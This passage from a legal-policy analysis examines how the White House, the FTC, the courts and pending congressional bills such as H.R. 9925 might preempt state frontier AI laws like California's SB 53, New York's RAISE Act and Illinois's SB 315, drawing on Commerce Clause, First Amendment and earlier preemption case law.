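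The FTC's policy statement was still a proposal on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that even a final version would preempt nothing by itself, because a court would have to adopt the FTC's theory. In the meantime, a company could face a federal investigation for doing what it thinks a state requires.

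The theory barely applies to the state frontier laws, because none of them requires a developer to change a model's answers. A developer may promise in its framework to train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas, but that is the developer's choice. It must also publish the framework, so it is hard to call the policy secret.

### The White House and Utah's HB 286

HB 286, written by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have made Utah one of the first states with a frontier AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers would have had to publish a safety plan. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million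 monthly users that minors could foreseeably access.

The user threshold applied only to companies that had already passed the other two, so a start-up that had not passed them would not have needed a child protection plan, even if its chatbot had 20 million teenage users. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, as California does, and let whistleblowers sue.

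On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", even though the bill dealt partly with child safety. The executive order had said that the administration's own proposal to Congress should not preempt state child safety laws. The bill had cleared a state House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the Senate.

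The letter had no legal force, and it is hard to know how much difference it made. EPIC estimates that more than 80 percent of the AI bills introduced in the states fail, most of them without White House intervention. But a president's staff rarely intervenes against a single bill in a friendly state, and the unanimous committee vote suggests that the bill had a reasonable chance of passing.

Fiefia then challenged a sitting senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. He will be in the Utah Senate in 2027 and could try again then.

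### The Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is the basis of the executive order's complaint that states regulate beyond their borders.

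*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that complaint hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork but produce almost none of it, so nearly all the affected farmers lived in other states. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that would have made state laws almost automatically invalid for controlling, in practice, business in other states. SB 53 is therefore not invalid merely because it affects how a company in Seattle trains its models.

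A challenger could still use the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a state law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California. To comply, the grower would have had to build a packing shed for about $200,000. The benefit to Arizona was that the boxes would identify the melons as coming from the state. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply the test to pork, but six of the nine preserved the test.

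Unlike pork producers, AI developers can argue that the stricter states could set the rules for everyone. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Ohio, but a developer can't cheaply train a separate frontier model for each state. This argument would be strong against a state that dictated how to train a model, but it is weak against a duty to publish a safety framework, since a developer that has written one for California can send much the same document to New York and Illinois. Illinois's yearly audit is a heavier burden, but still small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

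Size thresholds raise a different question because they might cover only out-of-state companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are based in San Francisco. If Illinois has no large frontier developers of its own, only companies from other states would pay for the audits it requires.

*Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) suggests that a state law doesn't violate the Commerce Clause merely because its burden falls on out-of-state companies. Maryland banned oil producers and refiners from running petrol stations in the state. It had no producers or refiners of its own, so the ban fell entirely on companies from elsewhere, while most of the independent dealers who benefited were local. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market rather than particular companies within it. Dealers from other states could still compete on the same terms as local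 ones.

But a size threshold can covertly favour in-state businesses. Massachusetts once let wineries that made 30,000 gallons a year or less sell their wine in more ways than larger wineries could. All the larger wineries were in other states. In *Family Winemakers of California v. Jenkins* (2010), a federal appeals court struck the law down, relying on both its effect and evidence that legislators had meant to help local wineries. Another appeals court upheld a similar Arizona threshold the same year, so the result depends heavily on the evidence of purpose and effect.

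The state frontier laws look more like Maryland's ban than the Massachusetts wine law. Illinois and New York adopted thresholds that California had already imposed on its own biggest AI companies, so it is difficult to claim that either state chose $500 million to exempt local businesses.

New York's exemption for academic research at its own accredited colleges is more vulnerable to challenge because it explicitly favours local institutions. A university in Ohio that trained a frontier model and offered it in New York could object. However, no university is known to have trained one, and a court that agreed with the objection could extend or remove the exemption and leave the rest of the law intact.

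### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. The limit on compelled speech matters more for frontier AI laws than the Commerce Clause does, because most of the duties they impose require writing something.

The easiest standard for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A requirement to publish a model's release date and supported languages in a transparency report should easily meet this standard, if the court treats the report as commercial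 speech.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states declined to apply the easy standard to part of a California law. That part required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about each. The court found that this made companies state opinions on controversial subjects, so it applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It held that the reporting requirement was probably unconstitutional.

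The same court had ruled weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, against a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content. The court treated those assessments as compelled speech even though they went to the state in confidence, so a state can't avoid the problem just by keeping reports secret.

A large developer could use both cases against SB 53, which requires it to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, because people disagree sharply about how large that risk is. The state could reply that the court was worried about officials pressing companies to suppress lawful speech. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the developer can report that it thinks the risks are negligible. The state would also have a better chance than usual under strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest. The argument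 over risk assessments is closer than either side is likely to admit, but if the state lost, it could still require the basic transparency reports.

xAI has already tested a simpler disclosure law. It sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, arguing that the required summary of training data compels speech and gives away trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. AB 2013 asks for facts about the data and not for the company's opinions, which puts it closer to *Zauderer* than to *X Corp*. The ruling is preliminary, and it gives only limited support to laws that ask developers for judgements about risk.

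### Laws that single out a few companies

A revenue threshold may also create its own First Amendment problem. Minnesota used to tax the paper and ink that newspapers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and one of them, the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Minneapolis Star* (1983) because it singled out the press and because the exemption made a few large newspapers pay nearly all of it. The Court did not require proof that the state had bad intentions, because a government with the power to tax selectively could use it to punish its critics.

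The state frontier laws may cover about as few companies as the 11 Minnesota publishers in *Minneapolis Star*. The Carnegie Endowment counted five to ten American frontier firms, though that number may have changed, and some of them have publicly criticised state regulation. Nobody seems to have used the case against an AI threshold yet, in court or elsewhere.

Social media companies similarly objected that a Texas law on content moderation applied only to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. A federal appeals court rejected the objection in 2022, finding that the largest platforms' size gave Texas a legitimate reason to treat them differently. The Supreme Court later vacated that judgment on other grounds. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that named a single company, because Chinese control of TikTok was a special characteristic that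 justified treating it differently.

States could defend a compute threshold in the same way. Training with more than 10^26 operations is a feature of the product, and legislators had some reason to think it is associated with new dangers. The $500 million revenue test is harder to defend on this ground, because a company's revenue has nothing to do with how dangerous its model is. The revenue test resembles Minnesota's exemption, which also spared small businesses.

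The comparison to Minnesota's newspaper tax probably fails, because that tax fell on publishing, while the frontier laws regulate companies for building a potentially dangerous product. A court may not consider AI developers part of the press. American laws also commonly exempt small firms from paperwork. The argument would be much stronger if a state set a threshold that covered only one company just after its chief executive had publicly criticized the governor.

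A duty that applies regardless of a company's size avoids this objection. SB 243, for example, covers all operators of companion chatbots, large or small.

### Court rulings and political pressure

xAI brought the suits that led to all the court orders on state AI laws described above. It obtained an agreed pause in Colorado and a temporary block in Minnesota, and it lost its first attempt against AB 2013. The Justice Department supported it in Colorado and Minnesota. Neither xAI nor the department appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, so the laws with compute and revenue thresholds remain untested in court.

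The funding threat and the letter to Utah have worked only through pressure, and the FTC's draft could too, by making companies nervous about obeying state law. MultiState describes the campaign as aimed partly at the president's Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. It has had less effect in states led by Democrats, such as New York and Illinois, which both finished their frontier laws after the executive order. Congress could override those laws, but the administration hasn't found a way to do so without Congress.

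Pressure also has an advantage over a lawsuit for the federal government, because states can't appeal it. Utah, for example, can't ask a judge to review a letter. Until the Commerce Department publishes its list, a state with an AI law has to guess whether its broadband funding is at risk, and it has no decision to challenge in court.

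## What would the bills in Congress displace?

Congress could block state AI laws with a single statute, which the administration hasn't managed to do through lawsuits and funding threats. The proposals in Congress have narrowed since 2025. The first would have blocked nearly every state law aimed at AI, while the main House bill, H.R. 9925, would block state rules on three subjects. Its Democratic sponsor now wants stricter state rules to survive even on those three.

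| Proposal | Operative words | State laws it would displace |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years (later five) |
| White House framework, March 2026 | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | None, because it only makes recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | The state frontier laws and probably several others, for three years |
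| H.R. 9925, July 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers | Rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | "Floor preemption" | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

### The moratorium and the White House framework

Senator Ted Cruz's proposed 2025 moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, states could have kept laws that facilitated AI, but not laws that restricted or regulated it. Almost any legal duty regulates something, so the moratorium would have blocked Colorado's rules on hiring software as well as any law on frontier models. It would have spared generally applicable laws, but according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI analysis, it would have replaced the laws it blocked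 with "essentially nothing".

The version that reached the Senate would have taken funding away from states that enforced AI rules (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Its supporters cut the period from ten years to five, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove it from the budget bill. The vote is good evidence that senators didn't want to displace state law without replacing it. It is weaker evidence of how they would vote on a bill that offered federal safety rules in exchange.

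The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026. Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* describes it as a four-page document that makes recommendations on seven themes but imposes no duties and preempts no state law. In it, the White House opposed state laws that regulate how companies develop models. Three months later, the Great American AI Act draft used the same distinction between developing a model and using it.

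Blackburn also released her own draft in March. It would preempt state laws only where they conflict with its provisions, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Courts would normally displace conflicting state laws even without such a clause, so the clause would change little.

### "Specifically regulating the development"

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from creating, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after a model is deployed, such as how companies offer it to customers.

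Bullock quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers nearly everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing what to train it for, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The clause applied to "any" model, while the draft's federal safety duties applied only to frontier developers. A company with a small model would therefore have faced neither state rules on development nor the federal duties.

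Commentators disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override laws such as Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum and Bullock both thought the state frontier laws were the most obvious targets. The definition supports their view, since those laws concern how developers test models and decide to release them.

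Bullock expected the clause to reach much further, because he thought courts would ask what a state law does and not how its drafters labelled it. He considered these laws almost certain to fall:

- Texas's TRAIGA, which among other things forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes;
- California's AB 2013, on training data;
- Colorado's SB 26-189, on decisions about people;
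- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

He was less sure about chatbot laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws regulate the company that operates a chatbot, but a company might have to change how it trains the model to comply.

The draft's transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States would have regained their power at the same time, so Congress would have had three years to decide whether exchanging state power for federal duties had worked. H.R. 9925 has no expiry date for either the federal duties or the preemption.

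### The three subjects in section 9

Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July, after seven weeks of revisions meant partly to narrow its preemption, according to an announcement archived by Capitol Releases. Section 9 of the bill drops the word "development" as the test and lists three subjects:

- **Risk transparency** covers a developer's disclosures about how it handles catastrophic risks and the results of its tests for them. It also covers disclosures about a model's characteristics, abilities, training or deployment, if they relate to those risks.
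- **Outside auditing and verification** covers assessments by anyone other than the developer. They may concern its work on catastrophic risks or its compliance with related rules, including rules that make it register or give others access to its model weights.
- **Incident reporting** covers reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, and about other events that bear on its potential for "catastrophic harm".

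No state or local government could "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on these subjects. Unlike the June draft, section 9 would probably not displace AB 2013, because a list of the copyrighted books in a model's training data is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

H.R. 9925 would displace the disclosure laws that states have passed, but its text may leave states free to pass stricter laws that directly limit the release of dangerous models. Section 9 doesn't mention such limits. For example, the ban on risky deployment in New York's original RAISE Act bill, which the state later dropped, was not a disclosure, audit or reporting requirement. The June draft would probably have blocked such a ban, since its definition of development included deciding whether a model was safe to deploy.

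A developer could reasonably respond that the bill gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and that a state ban on the same model could interfere with the Secretary's judgement. The bill makes that procedure the only one federal officials, including the president, can use, but doesn't extend the rule to states. A court would have to decide whether Congress left states out on purpose.

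### The four savings clauses

Section 9 also lists four kinds of state authority that it doesn't affect. A state law needs one of these exceptions only if it falls within the three subjects.

The clause on generally applicable law protects requirements that "do not target" AI developers, such as negligence law. A second clause lets states regulate how deployers and users use AI, including through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law. This clause applies only if the state doesn't impose substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A state could therefore require a hospital to report errors by its diagnostic software, but the clause wouldn't protect a rule requiring the developer to test the software before release.

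The clause on minors has no such condition. It protects laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms arising from the use of AI, including laws on age checks and content that promotes self-harm. Section 9 would still allow a state to require the developer of a companion chatbot to pay for an outside audit of its child safety, as California does.

The last clause covers a state government's own purchase and use of AI. California could try buying only from developers that publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Section 9 seems to allow this, and the state might get by contract some of the information it could no longer demand by law. But a developer that didn't want the state's business could ignore the condition.

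States would also keep a role in enforcement. The House bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and audit findings, and to sue developers for federal penalties and court orders. They must normally notify the US Attorney General before suing. If the US Attorney General has already sued over the same violation, a state can't sue while that case is pending, and a later federal suit puts an existing state suit on hold. The opt-in procedure depends on regulations that the Commerce Department may write, but the bill sets no deadline for them.

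### "New substantive obligations"

The bill doesn't define this phrase, and the word "new" could have at least three meanings.

- New could mean *later than the federal law*. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would then survive, since states enacted all three before H.R. 9925 was introduced, and only future laws would fall.
- It could mean *beyond what federal law requires*. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which matches the federal one, but not a shorter deadline.
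- It could mean *additional to a developer's duties under general law*. On this reading, section 9 would displace the disclosure, audit and reporting rules in all three state laws.

The first meaning is hard to defend given the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, which describes the clause as "aimed at" closely related state laws and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. A ban on enforcing state requirements also makes most sense if some already exist.

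But a summary is not part of a statute. The June draft barred states from "continuing in effect" their laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and H.R. 9925 omits those words and adds "new". California could argue from the text that the sponsors made these changes to protect existing state laws. That argument probably fails because the summary states the sponsors' aim so clearly, though a judge who gives little weight to legislative summaries might accept it.

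The word "substantive" is a smaller source of ambiguity. A state might copy the federal duties word for word, attach its own fines, and claim that it had created no new obligation, only another penalty for breaking an old one. The developer would reply that a duty to report to a state is different from a duty to report to the federal government. Congress could avoid most of this litigation by deleting "new" or giving a date.

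### A gap before the federal duties begin

Section 9 has no delayed start date, so it would normally take effect on the day the bill became law. The federal duties would take effect later, because large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents.

Suppose the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027. If section 9 covers existing laws, California could no longer enforce developers' duty to publish a framework from that day, while the federal duty might not apply until 1 March 2028. Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would never begin. Developers would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but a company that quietly stopped following its framework might face no penalty under either system. Delaying section 9 until the federal duties apply would prevent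 this gap in enforcement.

### Developers below 10^26

The federal duties in H.R. 9925 apply only to frontier developers, but the preemption clause protects a much larger group. The bill defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who builds, designs, codes, produces, trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use, and excludes only companies that do nothing but deploy one. A bank that trains its own fraud detector is an AI developer under this definition.

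Read alone, the definition suggests that a state couldn't make any developer publish its safety tests, even one with no federal duties. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks from "a frontier model". A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, so it can't pose a catastrophic risk in the bill's sense, even if it could help someone make a nerve agent. The transparency and audit subjects both depend on catastrophic risk, so they wouldn't cover a state rule about that model.

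A developer would have two good arguments against this reading. First, section 9 refers throughout to "an AI model", although the drafters could have used the bill's defined term, "frontier model". Second, section 3(f), which allows the compute threshold to rise, also directs the Under Secretary to set it to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. That instruction is circular if only models above the threshold can present such a risk. The drafters must have intended a broader meaning there, and may have intended it in section 9 too.

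Courts still seem more likely to adopt the narrower reading, because they usually apply a statute's own definitions. Each subject's heading also begins with "Frontier AI", and the summary from Trahan's office describes the clause as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". The bill sets no rules for safety testing below 10^26, so a state would have no federal rule to duplicate.

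#### Incident reporting is different

The incident-reporting subject covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The bill uses the phrase "catastrophic harm" elsewhere but doesn't define it. Read literally, the subject would stop a state from requiring the developer of a 5 × 10^25 model to report that it had lost control of the model. It might even block a rule requiring developers of self-driving software to report crashes, unless a savings clause applied. No federal duty would fill the gap, because only frontier developers have to report incidents to the Commerce Department.

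The bill's examples weaken this reading. They include theft of "model weights" and loss of control over a "deployed" model, and the bill's definitions of "model weight" and "deploy" both refer to frontier models. A court could conclude that Congress meant similar incidents involving similar models. But the examples may not limit the general phrase, because they follow the word "including" and one of them, the failure of a safety measure, isn't tied to any defined term.

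A state disclosure or audit rule for smaller developers would therefore be more likely to survive preemption than a duty to report incidents. The sponsors could settle the matter by replacing "an AI model" with "a frontier model".

#### Heavier rules for smaller models

If the narrower reading is right, states could impose stricter rules on developers below the federal threshold than on some above it. Suppose Illinois lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 operations and required every developer above it, whatever its revenue, to hire an auditor. A start-up that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations would need an auditor. If it trained its next model with 1.1 × 10^26, Illinois could no longer require an audit of its work on that model's catastrophic risks. Federal law wouldn't require one either, because the start-up would be in the lowest federal tier.

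The bill would also release some companies from duties they have today. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $250 million in annual AI spending is large under SB 53 but would be in the lowest tier of H.R. 9925. If section 9 displaced California's rule, nobody could require the developer to publish a framework.

### If the federal threshold rises

If the Under Secretary used section 3(f) to raise the compute threshold to 10^27, a developer whose only large model took 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer have federal duties. The model would also stop being a frontier model, so its risks would no longer count as catastrophic risks under the bill, and states could regulate it again. SB 53 has its own threshold of 10^26, so the developer might come back under California's rules without the state passing a new law.

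| Developer's largest model | Federal duties | State disclosure and audit rules | State incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 operations | None | Probably allowed | Doubtful |
| 5 × 10^26, with the federal threshold at 10^26 | Yes, depending on tier | Barred | Barred |
| 5 × 10^26, after the threshold rises to 10^27 | None | Probably allowed again | Doubtful |

An official who wanted to reduce companies' paperwork could therefore make them subject to three sets of state rules again. If courts adopted the broader reading, the same decision would leave developers with no comparable state or federal duties. Developers could not know which result to expect until someone sued.

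Raising the money thresholds, unlike raising the compute threshold, could end a company's audits without returning the subject to the states. If the Under Secretary doubled the spending threshold for large developers from $1 billion to $2 billion, a company that had spent $1.5 billion would drop to the lowest tier and no longer need an audit. Its model would still be a frontier model, so the states would still be barred from requiring an audit.

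### A floor instead of a ceiling

Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn the clause into "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force, while weaker ones would be preempted. This would remove most of the mismatch described above, because a state rule for developers below 10^26 is more protective than no federal rule, and so is an audit duty for a company in the lowest federal tier.

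Courts would have to decide whether to compare whole statutes or individual provisions, because a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some respects and weaker in others. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in H.R. 9925, and counts the theft of model weights as an incident only if someone is hurt. But SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and H.R. 9925 has no whistleblower section. A court comparing whole statutes would have to judge whether that protection makes up for the 12 extra days. Comparing individual provisions would be easier, and California would then probably lose its deadline but keep its whistleblower rules.

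Penalties are harder to rank because the stricter penalty would depend on how long a violation lasted. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The federal bill would cap fines at $1 million per violation but count each day as a separate violation.

A floor would also give companies little relief. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has already met a 15-day deadline, so displacing the slower rule saves it one extra report. The developer would still have to follow every stricter state rule. The revised bill would, in effect, add a federal regulator to the state ones. That may be a good idea, but it isn't the single national standard that industry has asked for.

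*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers that let AI do most of the work of building new models, a process called recursive self-improvement, would face extra disclosure and audit rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

On the same day as Trahan's outline, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a separate bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is a Republican from Utah, so their bill starts with bipartisan support, which Trahan's revision may lose.

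### Is the exchange worth it?

Bullock makes the most careful case for giving up some state law. He thinks the June draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, mainly because it would have let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write such rules for its audits. Developers will choose and pay their auditors, so he expects the auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. He adds that xAI has been able to comply with SB 53 with a framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

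He still opposed the draft as written, because it would have blocked laws that states might pass from 2027 through 2029, when the risks may be greater and voters more willing to act. He would accept what he calls "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

H.R. 9925, introduced after the draft he was discussing, comes close to that. It covers the same three subjects he named, but it would block future state laws on them permanently rather than for three years, so his worry about locking in the rules of 2026 applies more strongly to it. The match is also incomplete for companies in the lowest tier, because the bill would prevent states from requiring audits of them without requiring federal audits.

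State legislators have been less willing to trade. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill the White House had opposed. At a panel on 1 December, he objected to a three-year limit, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

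Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Section 9 divides the subject in roughly the same way. But he also plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, and section 9 would block its requirements for safety plans and incident reports. Only the bill's child protection plan would clearly fit within a savings clause.

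The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard. In November 2025, its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he attributed to faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws as a whole. Hardly any of the saving could come from ending state reporting requirements for a few frontier developers, because federal law would require those reports anyway.

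CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that preemption "for its own sake" wasn't the objective and that companies needed harmonised rules. His example was online safety law, where some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Section 9 wouldn't resolve this difficulty, because its savings clause for minors leaves age checks to the states. H.R. 9925 wouldn't affect most of the laws in the patchwork that most companies complain about.

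Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argued on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Courts could then apply ordinary conflict preemption where a company couldn't obey both federal and state law. He suggested that a strong enough federal law would become the common standard without having to forbid state laws.

The sponsors' positions have changed. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium and later accepted binding federal duties. Trahan accepted preemption after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to Bullock. Narrowing the preemption clause in July brought the sponsors at least one ally. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, was among the critics of the June draft's preemption. The group later supported H.R. 9925,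 according to a second announcement archived by Capitol Releases.

House Democrats were harder to persuade, and their votes matter more than Obernolte's after the election. The leaders of their AI commission said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at a minimum of 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. President Trump remains in office, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

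LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists H.R. 9925 as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and every unfinished bill expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Trahan would have to introduce her revised version as a new bill.

A floor could pass the House with Democratic votes alone. In the Senate, it would probably need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which means all 56 Democrats and at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto it. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard and has spent a year attacking state AI laws, so he would have little reason to sign a bill that protects the strictest ones. Overriding him would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, well beyond the Democratic majorities.

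Trump might sign a ceiling, but Democratic leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and many of their members objected even to a three-year freeze. A narrow ceiling like section 9 might still pass as part of a larger bargain, for example if Republicans accepted stronger audits or whistleblower protection in return. The industry has some reason to bargain, because the states will keep legislating if Congress does nothing. Democrats also gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments.

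Most likely, therefore, no federal statute will displace the state frontier laws in 2027. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins, so any later bill would displace rules that companies had already begun to follow.

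## Which kinds of obligation are most likely to survive preemption?

If Congress passes a preemption clause, judges will decide which state duties it displaces. The Supreme Court has interpreted similar clauses in statutes on cigarettes, medical devices, pesticides and immigration. In most of those cases, the result depended on what the state duty was about. Under the AI bills, the result would also depend on whether a state law singles out AI developers.

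### How courts have read similar clauses

Rose Cipollone, who had smoked for about 40 years, sued several cigarette makers, and her family continued the case after she died of lung cancer in 1984. A federal statute required health warnings on cigarette packets and barred states from imposing any further "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), most justices agreed that a duty under judge-made law can be a "requirement", because a company that loses a lawsuit has to change its behaviour or keep paying damages.

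The Court then asked what duty each of her claims rested on. It blocked the claim that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. It allowed claims about false statements, broken promises and careless research, because those duties either applied to every business or had nothing to do with advertising. A preemption clause can therefore block part of a lawsuit and leave the rest. Section 9 of H.R. 9925 covers disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, so a claim that a developer hid a danger is more likely to be preempted than a claim that it trained its model carelessly.

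In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery, even though the federal statute on medical devices bars state safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed the pacemaker onto the market because it resembled older devices, without deciding whether it was safe. The federal manufacturing and labelling rules applied to devices in general, and the state duties Lohr relied on applied to every manufacturer.

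Charles Riegel lost a similar case after a Medtronic catheter burst in his artery. The FDA had individually reviewed the catheter's design and label before approving it. That process takes about 1,200 hours per device, compared with 20 hours for the kind of review Lohr's pacemaker received. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a jury couldn't override the FDA's approval, even though Riegel, like Lohr, relied on general tort law.

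Under H.R. 9925, no official would approve a model before its release. Developers in the lowest tier would publish a report that nobody has to check, so they would look more like the pacemaker's manufacturer. A very large developer would have a better argument because it would have a licensed assessor, but the assessor would be a private body hired by the developer. The closest equivalent to FDA approval would be the Secretary of Commerce's decision to lift an emergency order after the developer fixed the problem.

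*Bates v. Dow* (2005) concerned the federal clause limiting state requirements for pesticide labels. Texas peanut farmers said that Dow's weedkiller, whose label recommended it wherever peanuts grow, had damaged their crops in the alkaline soil of western Texas. The Court held that the clause didn't cover claims about defective design or careless testing, even if a verdict might persuade Dow to change its label. It also held that a state may enforce a labelling duty equivalent to the federal one and award damages under its own law.

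This would help a state that copied the federal AI rules and added its own fines, but a developer could argue that section 9's ban on "new" obligations bars even a copied duty.

A state can't easily avoid preemption by rewording a law. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, and argued that the ban regulated sales, not slaughterhouses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court replied that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Bullock relies partly on this case for his broad reading of the Great American AI Act draft. He also contrasts the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" with "expressly regulates" in the federal junk email statute, which displaces a state law only if that law names the forbidden subject. A state ban on selling any model that hadn't passed the state's safety tests would therefore probably count as a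 rule about development.

Savings clauses can protect more state law than an industry expects. Federal immigration law bars states from penalising employers who hire unauthorised workers, "other than through licensing and similar laws". Arizona used that exception to suspend the business licences of such employers, who could lose them permanently after a second violation. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld Arizona's law 5–3 because it fell within the ordinary meaning of a licensing law, rejecting business groups' argument that Congress had meant a much narrower exception.

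On that approach, section 9's exception for the protection of minors could support strict state rules, including mandatory audits of chatbots. It probably wouldn't support a biological weapons reporting requirement that a state had relabelled as child protection.

### How a federal floor works in medical privacy

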